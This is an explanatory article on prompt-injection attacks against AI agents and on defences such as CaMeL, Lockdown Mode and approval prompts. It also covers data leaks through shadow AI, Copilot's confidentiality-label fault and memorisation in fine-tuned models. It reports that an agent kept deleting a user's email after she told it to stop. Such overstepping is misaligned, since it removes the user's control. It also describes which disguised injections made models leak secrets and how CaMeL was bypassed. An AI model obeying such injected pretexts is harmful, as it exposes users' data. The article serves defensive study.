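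Rahman and Kim studied rewording a page by hand, a kind of adaptation that takes much less effort. They ran an agent on a clean page and on a poisoned version of it, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked a dummy secret with the poisoned page but not with the clean one. This excludes leaks that would have happened without the attack.

GPT-4o resisted the plainly worded attacks, but its results on the disguised ones varied widely. Seven pages presented the leak as a routine technical step. The page that treated the secret as part of a checksum and the one that treated it as a configuration setting both worked in all 20 trials. A third, which used an address resembling a trusted one, worked in 70 per cent, and two others never worked. GPT-4o mini never leaked the secret on the configuration page, but it did so in 85 per cent of trials on a page that never worked on GPT-4o.

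Removing the agent's confidentiality rule raised the success rate of the reworded attacks only from 31.9 to 38.1 per cent, a smaller difference than the researchers saw between two identical runs. They conclude that GPT-4o carries out the injected step because it reads like part of the task, not because the attack overcomes a refusal. This explanation fits the results. It also fits the finding that an injected page which called the secret a credential never succeeded in extracting it, so a word associated with secrecy seems to have protected the secret better than the rule did.

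#### How much the wording matters

To test how much these rates depended on exact phrasing, Rahman and Kim wrote five new wordings of each of the two strongest pages and ran each wording ten times on GPT-4o. Across the five wordings of the checksum page, the success rate ranged from zero to 100 per cent and averaged 52 per cent. An attacker who tried two of the five at random would have an 82 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tried three would have a 96 per cent chance.

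The paper gives the 96 per cent figure prominence, but the results for the configuration page are less alarming. The original page worked every time. When the researchers reworded it in five ways, the new versions succeeded 14 per cent of the time on average. The best succeeded 70 per cent of the time, which means the other four always failed. An attacker who picked three of the five at random would have a 60 per cent chance of including the one that worked, and so a 42 per cent chance of success (0.6 × 0.7).

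Inventing a new pretext was harder still. The researchers wrote thirteen new pages, each with a different technical pretext for including the secret, and none succeeded in 130 trials. When they put four such pretexts into the checksum page that already worked, 10 of 40 trials succeeded. A working page is therefore especially valuable to attackers, because others can copy it and change the details.

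SecAlign is a published defence that trains a model to ignore injected instructions. It blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials, which confirmed that the researchers had set it up properly, but with the reworded pages the model leaked the secret in 32.5 per cent of trials. SecAlign's designers had trained it on text tasks and not on agents with tools, so the test was outside its intended use, though firms might well use it with such agents.

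Because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models in the study are small, the study is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed against a model such as Opus 5 or Astra. It is still good evidence that a score on plainly worded attacks can mislead. None of the 48 attempts against ChatGPT succeeded, but the researchers calculate that the true success rate could be up to 7.4 per cent.

### Injections that resemble social engineering

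In its March 2026 account of prompt injection, OpenAI describes a similar change in the attacks it encounters. An early injection could be as simple as instructions to AI agents inserted into a Wikipedia article. As models became less likely to obey such instructions, attackers began to borrow techniques from social engineering, which deceives people with a plausible pretext. OpenAI writes that the most effective real-world injections increasingly use these techniques. It gives no counts, but it sees attacks on its products that outsiders do not.

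The 50 per cent success rate applies to a single email about a restructuring meeting, combined with one user request that sent ChatGPT looking for what the email pretended to offer. A user who asked only for a summary might have been safer. OpenAI does not give the number of trials, and the figure does not measure ChatGPT's general failure rate.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and some lies will succeed, so the employer caps refunds and has other systems flag suspicious messages. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does, but says that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

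The comparison makes sense for a single conversation, but it understates how easily an attacker can reuse a successful attack. A lie that fools one worker may not fool the next, but thousands of firms may run the same model, so an attacker who finds a page or email that works on one copy has a good chance with the others.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence from real attacks than from tests. Researchers demonstrated both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and Microsoft found no sign that attackers had exploited either flaw. OpenAI writes that attacks on ChatGPT most often try to make it send secret information from a conversation to a third party, and that most of these attempts it knows about fail because the model refuses. It doesn't give the number of attempts or successes, so a success rate can't be calculated.

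In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found instructions for AI reviewing tools hidden in 17 research papers posted online. The instructions, in white or very small text, were to review the paper favourably. This is the CV trick from the NCSC's example, used by real authors. The hidden text shows that they tried it, but not that any reviewer used an AI tool on those papers or that the tool followed the instructions.

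In February 2026, an attack on Cline, a maker of programming tools, did cause damage. Cline used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could file about its software. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in a report's title could make the agent run an outsider's code, which could expose the credentials Cline used to publish new versions. Shortly after Khan made the flaw public, someone used stolen credentials to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed the agent OpenClaw on users' computers. This version had about 4,000 downloads before Cline withdrew it. According to Khan, another person had found his test of the method and used it against Cline.

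The stolen credentials and unwanted installations are real losses, but the harm was small compared with what the same access would have allowed, because OpenClaw is ordinary software. The injection was only the first step, and the rest of the attack relied on conventional weaknesses in how Cline built and published its software.

Neither case gives a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. Laboratory tests don't provide a real-world rate either, since a real attacker may have only one chance at a particular firm but can reach many firms at once. Anthropic notes that a single injection on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it. If 10,000 assistants read a page that works 0.2 per cent of the time, it will succeed against 20 of them on average. In Rahman and Kim's tests, some wordings of a single attack never worked and others always did, so an attacker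 who tests pages privately before publishing one can expect to do much better than the average wording would.

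## Designing systems that limit what a successful injection can do

No published defence makes a model ignore every injection, so developers also have to plan for the attacks that succeed. OpenAI recommends designing agents so that the harm stays limited even when an attacker deceives the model. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that, in the worst case, an attacker with an injection can do anything the agent could do for its user. The limits have to come from ordinary code around the model, because that code applies the same rules however the attacker words the text.

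### Dropping to the sender's privileges

David C, drawing on an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, writes that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger can email the kitchen firm but can't open its price files or write from the sales manager's address. The assistant shouldn't be able to do those things either while it reads the stranger's email, so that an injection gains the attacker nothing.

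Taken literally, the rule also forbids much of what the firm wants. For example, a customer's request for a quotation comes from outside the firm, and answering it requires access to the price file. One way around this is to have a component without privileges read the email and leave the privileged work to a second component that never sees it.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models to limit what an injection can do. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can use that name to have the software display the summary, without receiving the text itself.

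*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out. If the privileged model needs a customer's address from an email, the quarantined model has to find it, and an injection can make that model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the quotation to the attacker without having read the injection.

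### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close this gap. A capability here is a tag on a piece of data that records where the data came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

Suppose the sales manager types, "Find the latest email from the Harbour Café and send the price of the oven they want to the address they give." CaMeL would turn this into a short program, roughly as follows.

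```
email   = find_latest_email(sender="Harbour Café")
oven    = ask_reader("Which oven does this email ask about?", email)
address = ask_reader("Where should the quotation go?", email)
price   = look_up_price(oven)
send_email(recipient=address, body=price)
```

1. The planner, a privileged model, writes the program from the manager's request alone. The software has not fetched the email yet, so nothing in it can affect the program.
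2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and tags it as an outsider's text.
3. The reader, a quarantined model, extracts the name of the oven and the address. The interpreter gives both values the email's tag, because they came from the email.
4. The interpreter looks up the price. It tags the result with both of its origins, the price file and the email that determined which price to fetch.
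5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny". The firm's policy might allow quotations only to addresses in its customer records. For any other address, the software can block the email or ask the manager.

If the email also contains an order to open the contracts folder, the order fails because the reader has no tool for opening it and the program has no line that does so. If the order is to send the quotation elsewhere, the reader can return the attacker's address, but the policy then stops the outgoing email. An order to name a different oven would succeed, because a policy about recipients would not prevent the café from receiving the wrong price.

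The protection in the last step is only as good as the policy, which somebody has to write and maintain. Willison praises CaMeL for relying on established security engineering instead of more AI, but says that after two decades in application security, he is nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, messaging and travel tasks with injections in the data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which presents a rival system, reproduces CaMeL's published results for two models. Attacks succeeded in none of 963 trials with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one with OpenAI's o4-mini.

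The share of tasks completed varied much more. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5 and 81.4 per cent, depending on the task type. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half of the tasks in three categories but only 1.4 per cent of the travel tasks. The defence was the same, so the gap between the models probably reflects how well each could work within it.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another rival system, reports its own test of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. CaMeL's code had to be adapted for the test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Neither comparison includes an agent without any defence, so the figures don't show how much CaMeL itself reduces performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) did include an undefended agent when it tested an extended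 version of CaMeL with five models. The reduction in performance tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones.

Some requests do not suit the design, however good the model is. If the manager types "do whatever the café asks", the planner cannot write the program, because the steps are in an email it must not read. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think that an email assistant will very rarely need to take its sequence of steps from untrusted text. That is reasonable for quotations, where the firm knows in advance that it will look up a price and send it. It is less convincing for a mixed inbox, where one customer wants a price and another wants to cancel an order, unless the planner writes a separate branch for each possibility.

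### Attacks on the plan and between agents

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where each click depends on what the last one produced. The planner has to write a branch in advance for each screen that might appear. The resulting plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the protected agent completed 28 per cent on a single attempt and 57 per cent when allowed five attempts at each.

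The researchers also found an attack, which they call branch steering, that adds nothing to the plan. Many websites show cookie notices, so the planner includes a branch for closing them. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and when the agent clicked to close it, the click led to the attacker's site. Checking the screen against the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of the attack, and a check by a second model had trouble telling fake notices from real ones without also blocking harmless tasks. CaMeL's recipient policy has no obvious equivalent here, because the position of a click on the screen doesn't show what the click will do.

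Peters-Gill and colleagues broke CaMeL's guarantee differently, by connecting several agents that each ran their own copy of CaMeL. A coordinating agent received a request to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on the workplace chat service Slack. It obtained the data from a database agent, then passed the summary to a notification agent. But the database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address.

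The coordinator's planner never read the injection, but its program inserted the summary into a sentence addressed to the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The notification agent's planner therefore read the injection as a trusted instruction and added a line that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers had configured no policies. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have helped, but a policy that trusts any address in the user's request would not have, because the attacker's address was in what the agent took to be that request.

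The repair sends instructions and data through separate channels, so that a value keeps its tag when it passes between agents. On a benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0 per cent with the repair. Separate copies therefore stop most standard attacks, but an attacker who knows how the agents are connected can target the points where values lose their tags.

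*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL also lacks a mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and describes leaks in it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a different kind of formal check, which examines every path through the program before any tool runs. It can therefore enforce a rule such as "on every path, a manager approves a discount before the quotation goes out". CaMeL tests each action just before carrying it out, so it catches a violation in a plan's last step only after all the other steps have run. When the new check finds a path that breaks the rule, it returns that path to the planner to guide a rewrite of the program. It simplifies loops to keep the analysis manageable, so it may reject some safe plans.

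### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

A firm whose assistant has only one or two jobs may not need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. CaMeL is their example of one of the six, "code then execute".

| Design | What it forbids | What hostile text can still do |
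|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing through those results, though a hostile request can pick the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | Any action outside a plan made before reading untrusted text | Change the details of a planned action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document cannot call harmful tools or influence how others treat the rest | Distort the result for its own document |
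| Dual LLM | The planner cannot read untrusted text, and the reader cannot call tools | Change the value that the reader returns |
| Code then execute | Any action outside a program written in advance | Change values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The model cannot refer back to the user's wording when it writes its answer | Influence the query that the software built from that wording |

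A design can block some attacks and still allow the one the attacker wants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider map-reduce suitable for screening CVs. If a separate model scored each CV, hidden text in one could not lower a rival's score, but it could still raise the candidate's own. The recruiter would need another safeguard, such as reading the CVs that score well.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several designs. The kitchen firm might use one assistant that answers quotation requests and can read only the price list, and another that searches the contracts but reads no outside mail.

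### What vendors have deployed

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal and self-service business accounts on 4 June. The setting ends live browsing, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and stops code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, from using the network. Fixed rules impose these limits, so an injection cannot override them. Willison (2026) welcomes the setting for this reason and because it blocks the route by which stolen data would leave. Of his three conditions for theft, that route is the easiest to remove without making an assistant much less useful. He also infers from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data against a determined attacker.

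OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will stop every theft. It names connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. It advises administrators not to enable untrusted apps, or actions that change data in trusted apps if an attacker might see the change. Lockdown Mode does not restrict network access for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It also leaves ChatGPT's memory feature unchanged, and users of personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. A false memory from a locked chat could therefore, in principle, affect an unlocked one.

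For everyone else, ChatGPT relies partly on a check of outgoing links that OpenAI calls Safe Url, which can ask the user to confirm a request. OpenAI promises only that the check prevents data from leaking unnoticed through the address itself. An address that passes may still lead to a page full of false or hostile text.

Google's counterpart protects the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the model planning the agent's actions does read web pages, so an injection can deceive it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or vetoes each action. It receives a description of the action but not the page, a design partly inspired by CaMeL. The guarantee is weaker than CaMeL's because the critic is a language model and might approve a harmful action that appears to serve the user's goal.

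Chrome also has some fixed limits, such as opening addresses written by the model only if they are already public, much as ChatGPT does. Google's design also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task, with separate lists for sites it may read and sites where it may click or type. The initial version had only the list for clicking and typing. The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrated data theft across sites using OpenAI's Atlas browser, and found that a successful injection in Chrome would meet the preconditions for the same attack.

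Microsoft has chosen an approach closer to CaMeL's tags. Its software labels everything an agent reads with how far to trust it and who may see it, and anything derived from several sources gets the strictest combination. In one example, Alex's agent reads a sales preview from Priya and a question from Marco, who is not entitled to the figures. The people allowed to read an answer based on both emails are

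{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software will therefore not send the answer to Marco unless a person approves it. This example involves no attacker, which shows that the rule also guards against an agent's ordinary mistakes.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could try these labels as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework toolkit. Developers have to label their data sources themselves, and the software treats the output of any tool they forget to label as trusted and public. The labels can also be too strict. Once the agent has read one untrusted item, the software treats the rest of the run as untrusted. At the kitchen firm, where the assistant reads strangers' mail all day, a rule against sending email during an untrusted run would block almost every reply or pass it to the sales manager for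 approval.

### Do people approve too readily?

CaMeL, Safe Url and Microsoft's labels can all refer a case to a person when the rules do not settle it. This helps only if the person can recognise a dangerous request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but an injection makes it copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the raw invoices.

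With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3 per cent when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5 per cent when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's steps. An interface that stated the combined consequence, for example that the attachment contained data from raw invoices, lowered the rate to 24.2 per cent. This last benefit is uncertain, because the statistical range for the difference includes zero. Better information also increased the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and reduced approval of legitimate requests from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent.

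Real reviewers may do worse than these volunteers, because a manager who has approved two hundred harmless emails has less reason to suspect the next one than someone in a study where half the requests are unsafe. Hossain and colleagues also tested letting their monitoring software block actions without asking anyone, and the share of unsafe effects fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the result supports letting code stop clear violations before a person has to judge them.

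Users who write rules in advance to avoid hasty approvals may let through more excessive actions than users who judge each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people without professional software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent. The agent sometimes exceeded its task, though no injection caused it to. One group approved or refused every action. Another wrote rules to allow, forbid or ask about spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. About 60 per cent of the excessive actions went through in the group with rules, compared with about 40 per cent in the group that judged every action.

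The rules were weak because people had put off deciding what to allow. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually approved the agent's requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

Outside experiments, many users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 cases, and prompts that did not explain what a command would do contributed to 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver work, not growing trust. A product that stops asking because of repeated approvals could therefore do so when the user does not trust it any more than before.

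Approval is therefore most useful when requests are rare and a person can judge them from what is on the screen, for example when a new recipient is shown beside the full text of an email. Even then, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker may encode stolen data in invisible characters. Code also has to enforce the pause for approval. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her email and carried on when she told it to stop.

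### Harm that needs no forbidden action

All these measures restrict what an agent does, but some injections only change what it tells people. A hostile email could make the kitchen firm's assistant leave a complaint out of Monday's summary, or falsely report that a supplier had confirmed a delivery. Neither CaMeL nor Lockdown Mode closes this gap. Under CaMeL, the reader would return the false summary and the interpreter would tag it as an outsider's text, but the policy would still let the manager read it, since showing someone a summary of their own mail is normally harmless.

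False text can also lead someone with more authority than the agent to act. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an injection that adds a line to an email the user requested, telling the recipient, a colleague, to approve a sensitive request or ignore a security alert. The agent is permitted to send email to that colleague, who has good reason to trust the sender. If a tag marking the text's origin stayed attached, the mail program could show which sentences came from outside, but the colleague would still have to notice the marking and check with the sender.

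## How data leaks through AI systems without an attacker

Stealing data through prompt injection requires an attacker to write hostile text, but confidential data can also leak without an attack. An employee may paste it into an outside chatbot, or the firm's own assistant or model may reveal it to someone who should not have it. In these cases, security tools have no malicious message or suspicious server to detect.

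### Staff who paste text into outside services

When the kitchen firm's sales manager pastes a contract into a chatbot's website and asks for a summary, the browser encrypts the text and sends it to the provider, whose servers run the model and usually store the conversation. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools should catch this, either in the browser or at a gateway that can decrypt the traffic.

The best-known case dates from spring 2023, when Samsung's semiconductor division had just allowed its staff to use ChatGPT. Korean press reports described three incidents in about three weeks. In two, employees gave ChatGPT source code they wanted to fix or improve. In the third, an employee gave it the contents of a recorded meeting to turn into minutes. Samsung first capped prompts at 1,024 bytes, about 170 words of English, and later barred such tools from company devices. The cap would have blocked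 most source files, but not a short summary of the company's plans for next year.

Current figures come mostly from companies that sell protection against the problem. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Zscaler, a cloud security company, found more than 410 million data loss prevention (DLP) violations involving ChatGPT in its customers' AI traffic for 2025, 99 per cent more than the year before. The article's headline is based on a 93 per cent rise in all the company data that staff sent to AI tools, whether sensitive or not. Violations therefore grew at about the same rate as the data sent, which suggests that staff used the tools more, not that they became more careless. The comparison is rough because the violations figure covers only ChatGPT, while the data figure covers all AI tools.

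A violation means only that data matched a customer's rule. A loose rule for eight-digit numbers will produce many harmless matches, and a leak that matches no rule is not counted. Grammarly, a writing assistant, accounted for 38 per cent of the transfers, ahead of ChatGPT with 21 per cent. Someone who lets Grammarly correct an email may not think of this as sending it to an outside company.

BlackFog, which sells controls on the data that reaches AI tools, commissioned a survey of 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 staff. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI* (Coker, 2026) reports that 47 per cent had experienced exposure of sensitive data through an AI tool, and that 77 per cent of these incidents involved a tool the company had approved. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026)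 describes the 77 per cent as a share of affected organisations, which seems more likely in a survey of this kind. Either way, unapproved tools are only part of the problem. Approved tools probably carry most of the traffic, so the figure does not show that they are riskier.

The 47 per cent figure may be too low, because only 48 per cent of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. A company without such records could have missed a leak.

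### Why a paraphrase gets past pattern matching

DLP mostly checks the form of a text, not its meaning. Suppose an internal memo contains the sentence "We will close the Leeds warehouse on 30 June and make 41 staff redundant." A manager asks a chatbot, "How should I break it to forty-odd people that their depot shuts this summer?" The two sentences share no words, but the question reveals the plan. A rule that searches for "Leeds warehouse" would miss it, even though the manager was not trying to evade the rule.

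Software that compares meanings could do better by matching the question to the memo, as many retrieval systems do, and raising an alarm when the two are close. But the firm would first have to tell the software which documents were secret, and innocent questions about closing a warehouse would also set off the alarm. Meaning alone doesn't determine whether a text is confidential, either. The sentence about Leeds becomes harmless once the firm announces the closure, but a tool that inspects only the prompt has no information about what the public already knows.

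### What providers keep and train on

Once the text has left the firm, the provider's terms apply. In *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, Mascellino (2026) reports the NCSC's warning that consumer AI services may store what employees enter or use it to improve the service. "Shadow AI" means AI tools that staff use outside their organisation's approved systems.

Data terms differ between personal and business accounts. In August 2025, Anthropic told users of its personal plans that it would train on their new chats unless they opted out. It would keep chats used for training for up to five years, compared with 30 days for users who opted out. The change did not apply to its business plans or its API. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training by default on data sent through its API, though it could keep the data for 30 days to check for abuse. Providers revise these terms, so a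 firm has to check the current contract for its account type.

A business contract reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the provider still receives the text, and an intruder or a court may obtain whatever the provider stores. For several months in 2025, a US court order required OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, though it exempted ChatGPT's enterprise and education versions.

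The contract also protects only text that staff enter through the business account. Paterson (2026) argues in *Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work* that workers don't distinguish between paid and free tools. Paterson runs Harmonic Security, a security vendor, but the claim is plausible because the personal and business versions of a chatbot can look almost the same.

### Files that were open to the whole company

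A company's AI assistant can reveal confidential data without breaking any access rule. The problem often starts years earlier, when someone shares a folder with the whole company to save time, or nobody removes members' access after a project ends. The files stay private in practice because hardly anyone knows they exist. The assistant searches everything an employee is allowed to open, so a question about next year's budget can turn up a salary file the employee wouldn't have known to look for.

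Suppose such a file is open to all 300 of the kitchen firm's staff, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance in any month of asking a question that retrieves it. If the chances are independent, the probability that somebody finds the file is

- within a month: 1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26 per cent
- within a year: 1 − 0.999^3,600 ≈ 97 per cent

These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows how a file can go unnoticed for years and then be found soon after an assistant is introduced.

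Access control should have prevented this, but it worked as configured. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, writes that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, and that security experts worry about how much that includes. The video in the title was a joke, so it is not evidence of a leak.

Named cases are scarce, perhaps because companies have little reason to disclose that employees have seen confidential data such as colleagues' salaries. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls a "staggering" lack of guardrails when Copilot launched, which let it access files across SharePoint. A survey of security leaders by CoreView, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose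 confidential data, according to Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*. The survey measured concern about such exposure and does not show how often it happens.

### When Copilot ignored confidential labels

A firm may want to keep some material away from its AI assistant even when the employee using it is entitled to read that material. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules in Microsoft Purview can keep emails and documents with certain sensitivity labels away from Copilot. In early 2026, Copilot Chat did not apply these rules to emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, a fault Microsoft tracked as CW1226324.

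Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how the rule should work. The author sent an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Microsoft had already fixed the fault on the author's system, so Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. While the fault was active, Copilot could summarise such an email.

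Microsoft recorded the fault as active from 21 January. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* points out that this could be the date of either the first customer reports or the software change that caused the fault, so it may have started earlier. On 3 February, Microsoft logged the problem, attributed it to an unspecified "code issue" and began deploying a fix, all within three hours. The fix was still reaching some customers on 19 February. Microsoft later announced that it had updated enterprise customers worldwide. The Stack suggests that the fault attracted little attention for two weeks because Microsoft's first alert described it only as Copilot "improperly summarizing" emails.

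#### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft replied that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". The first claim is probably true, since Microsoft says users had written the affected emails themselves. The published accounts do not identify anyone who received an email they should not have seen.

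The DLP rule was meant to keep confidential emails out of Copilot, even when the user was allowed to read them, and it failed. A firm can have good reasons for wanting this. An employee can paste Copilot's summary into another message without the label that protected the original. Keeping the text out of Copilot also protects it from injections like EchoLeak. A client's contract might forbid AI processing, whoever reads the result. Sent emails often quote the messages they answer, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read these whole threads, including other people's words.

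The policies were still configured, but Copilot did not apply them. According to TechInformed, public copies of the incident record do not state when the defect first appeared, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations. Customers had little chance of discovering the fault themselves. Even the professional Microsoft 365 writer who ran the Project Bunny test learned of it from a reader's comment.

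#### Wider coverage for the DLP rules

In a notice first published on 19 February, Microsoft announced a separate change that extended the rules to labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any storage location. Previously, according to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), a background service looked up each file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address, so the rules did not cover files stored only on a laptop. After the change, the Office program supplies the label directly. Microsoft scheduled the change for mid-April to May 2026. It closed a different gap from CW1226324, which affected emails that the rules were already supposed to cover.

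Neither change helps with confidential files that nobody has labelled. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would keep such items out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork assistant if Purview had already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

### Models that repeat the data they were trained on

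Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The kitchen firm might fine-tune one on ten years of customer letters to teach it the house style, and the model could memorise customers' details as well. Anyone who can use the model could then type the beginning of a letter and receive a real customer's phone number. Access controls on the original letters would not prevent this, because the model can produce the number without opening them. A DLP tool could catch the number only if the firm had set it up to check the model's output against customer records.

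Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a detail must appear in the training data before a model will repeat it. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters on 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks, and added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the words that had preceded a detail in training and checked whether the detail appeared in its output.

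With LLaMA-3.2-1B, the success rate was 16.4 per cent for details that had appeared 5 times, 64.4 per cent for those that had appeared 10 times and 94.7 per cent for those that had appeared 20 times. With Gemma-3-1B, the rate stayed near zero up to 10 repetitions but reached 61.7 per cent at 50. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 details at different frequencies. None leaked after one appearance, but 36 per cent did after 5 and 98 per cent after 50.

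The attacker had an advantage in the experiment because they knew the exact words before each detail. Nearly half of the ordinary examples had also trained the models to pick out personal details from a text and repeat them, and few firms would want a letter-writing model to do that.

#### Training with differential privacy

The researchers also tried differentially private training, which limits how far any one example can change the model at each step and then adds random noise. Its guarantee compares two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in a single example. For any set S of possible trained models,

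P(train(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(train(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means one example can make less difference. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the details in 9,600 attempts.

That result is much better than the formula guarantees. Since e^5 is about 148, the formula allows a single example to make some outcomes about 148 times as likely. With 50 copies of the same detail, the exponent grows to 250, and the formula no longer rules anything out. The zero therefore applies only to the attacks the researchers tried, and a stronger attack might still recover something.

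The protection also reduced accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, LLaMA's score fell from 78.8 to 47.4 per cent, and VaultGemma's fell from 54.1 to 32.4 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve. Gemma-2 lost the least, from 86.5 to 73.8 per cent. Limiting each example's influence without adding noise preserved accuracy but did not reliably protect against leakage. It delayed leakage in two models but raised Gemma-3's leakage rate at 50 repetitions from 61.7 to 83.3 per cent.

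#### Real records and attackers who know less

Repetition predicted leakage much less well in real medical records. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model produced it. The two studies are compatible, because Noor and colleagues repeated identical passages, while a patient's name appears in many different sentences. Deleting duplicate records should therefore reduce leakage, but a firm cannot rely on it to prevent all leakage.

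Szep and colleagues also tested the model before fine-tuning, which helps distinguish memorized names from guesses. Given the words before a name and the name's first letter, Llama 3.2 1B produced the correct name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards. The correct answers covered only 15 different names both times, so in this test fine-tuning made the model produce some names more often but did not increase the number of names exposed.

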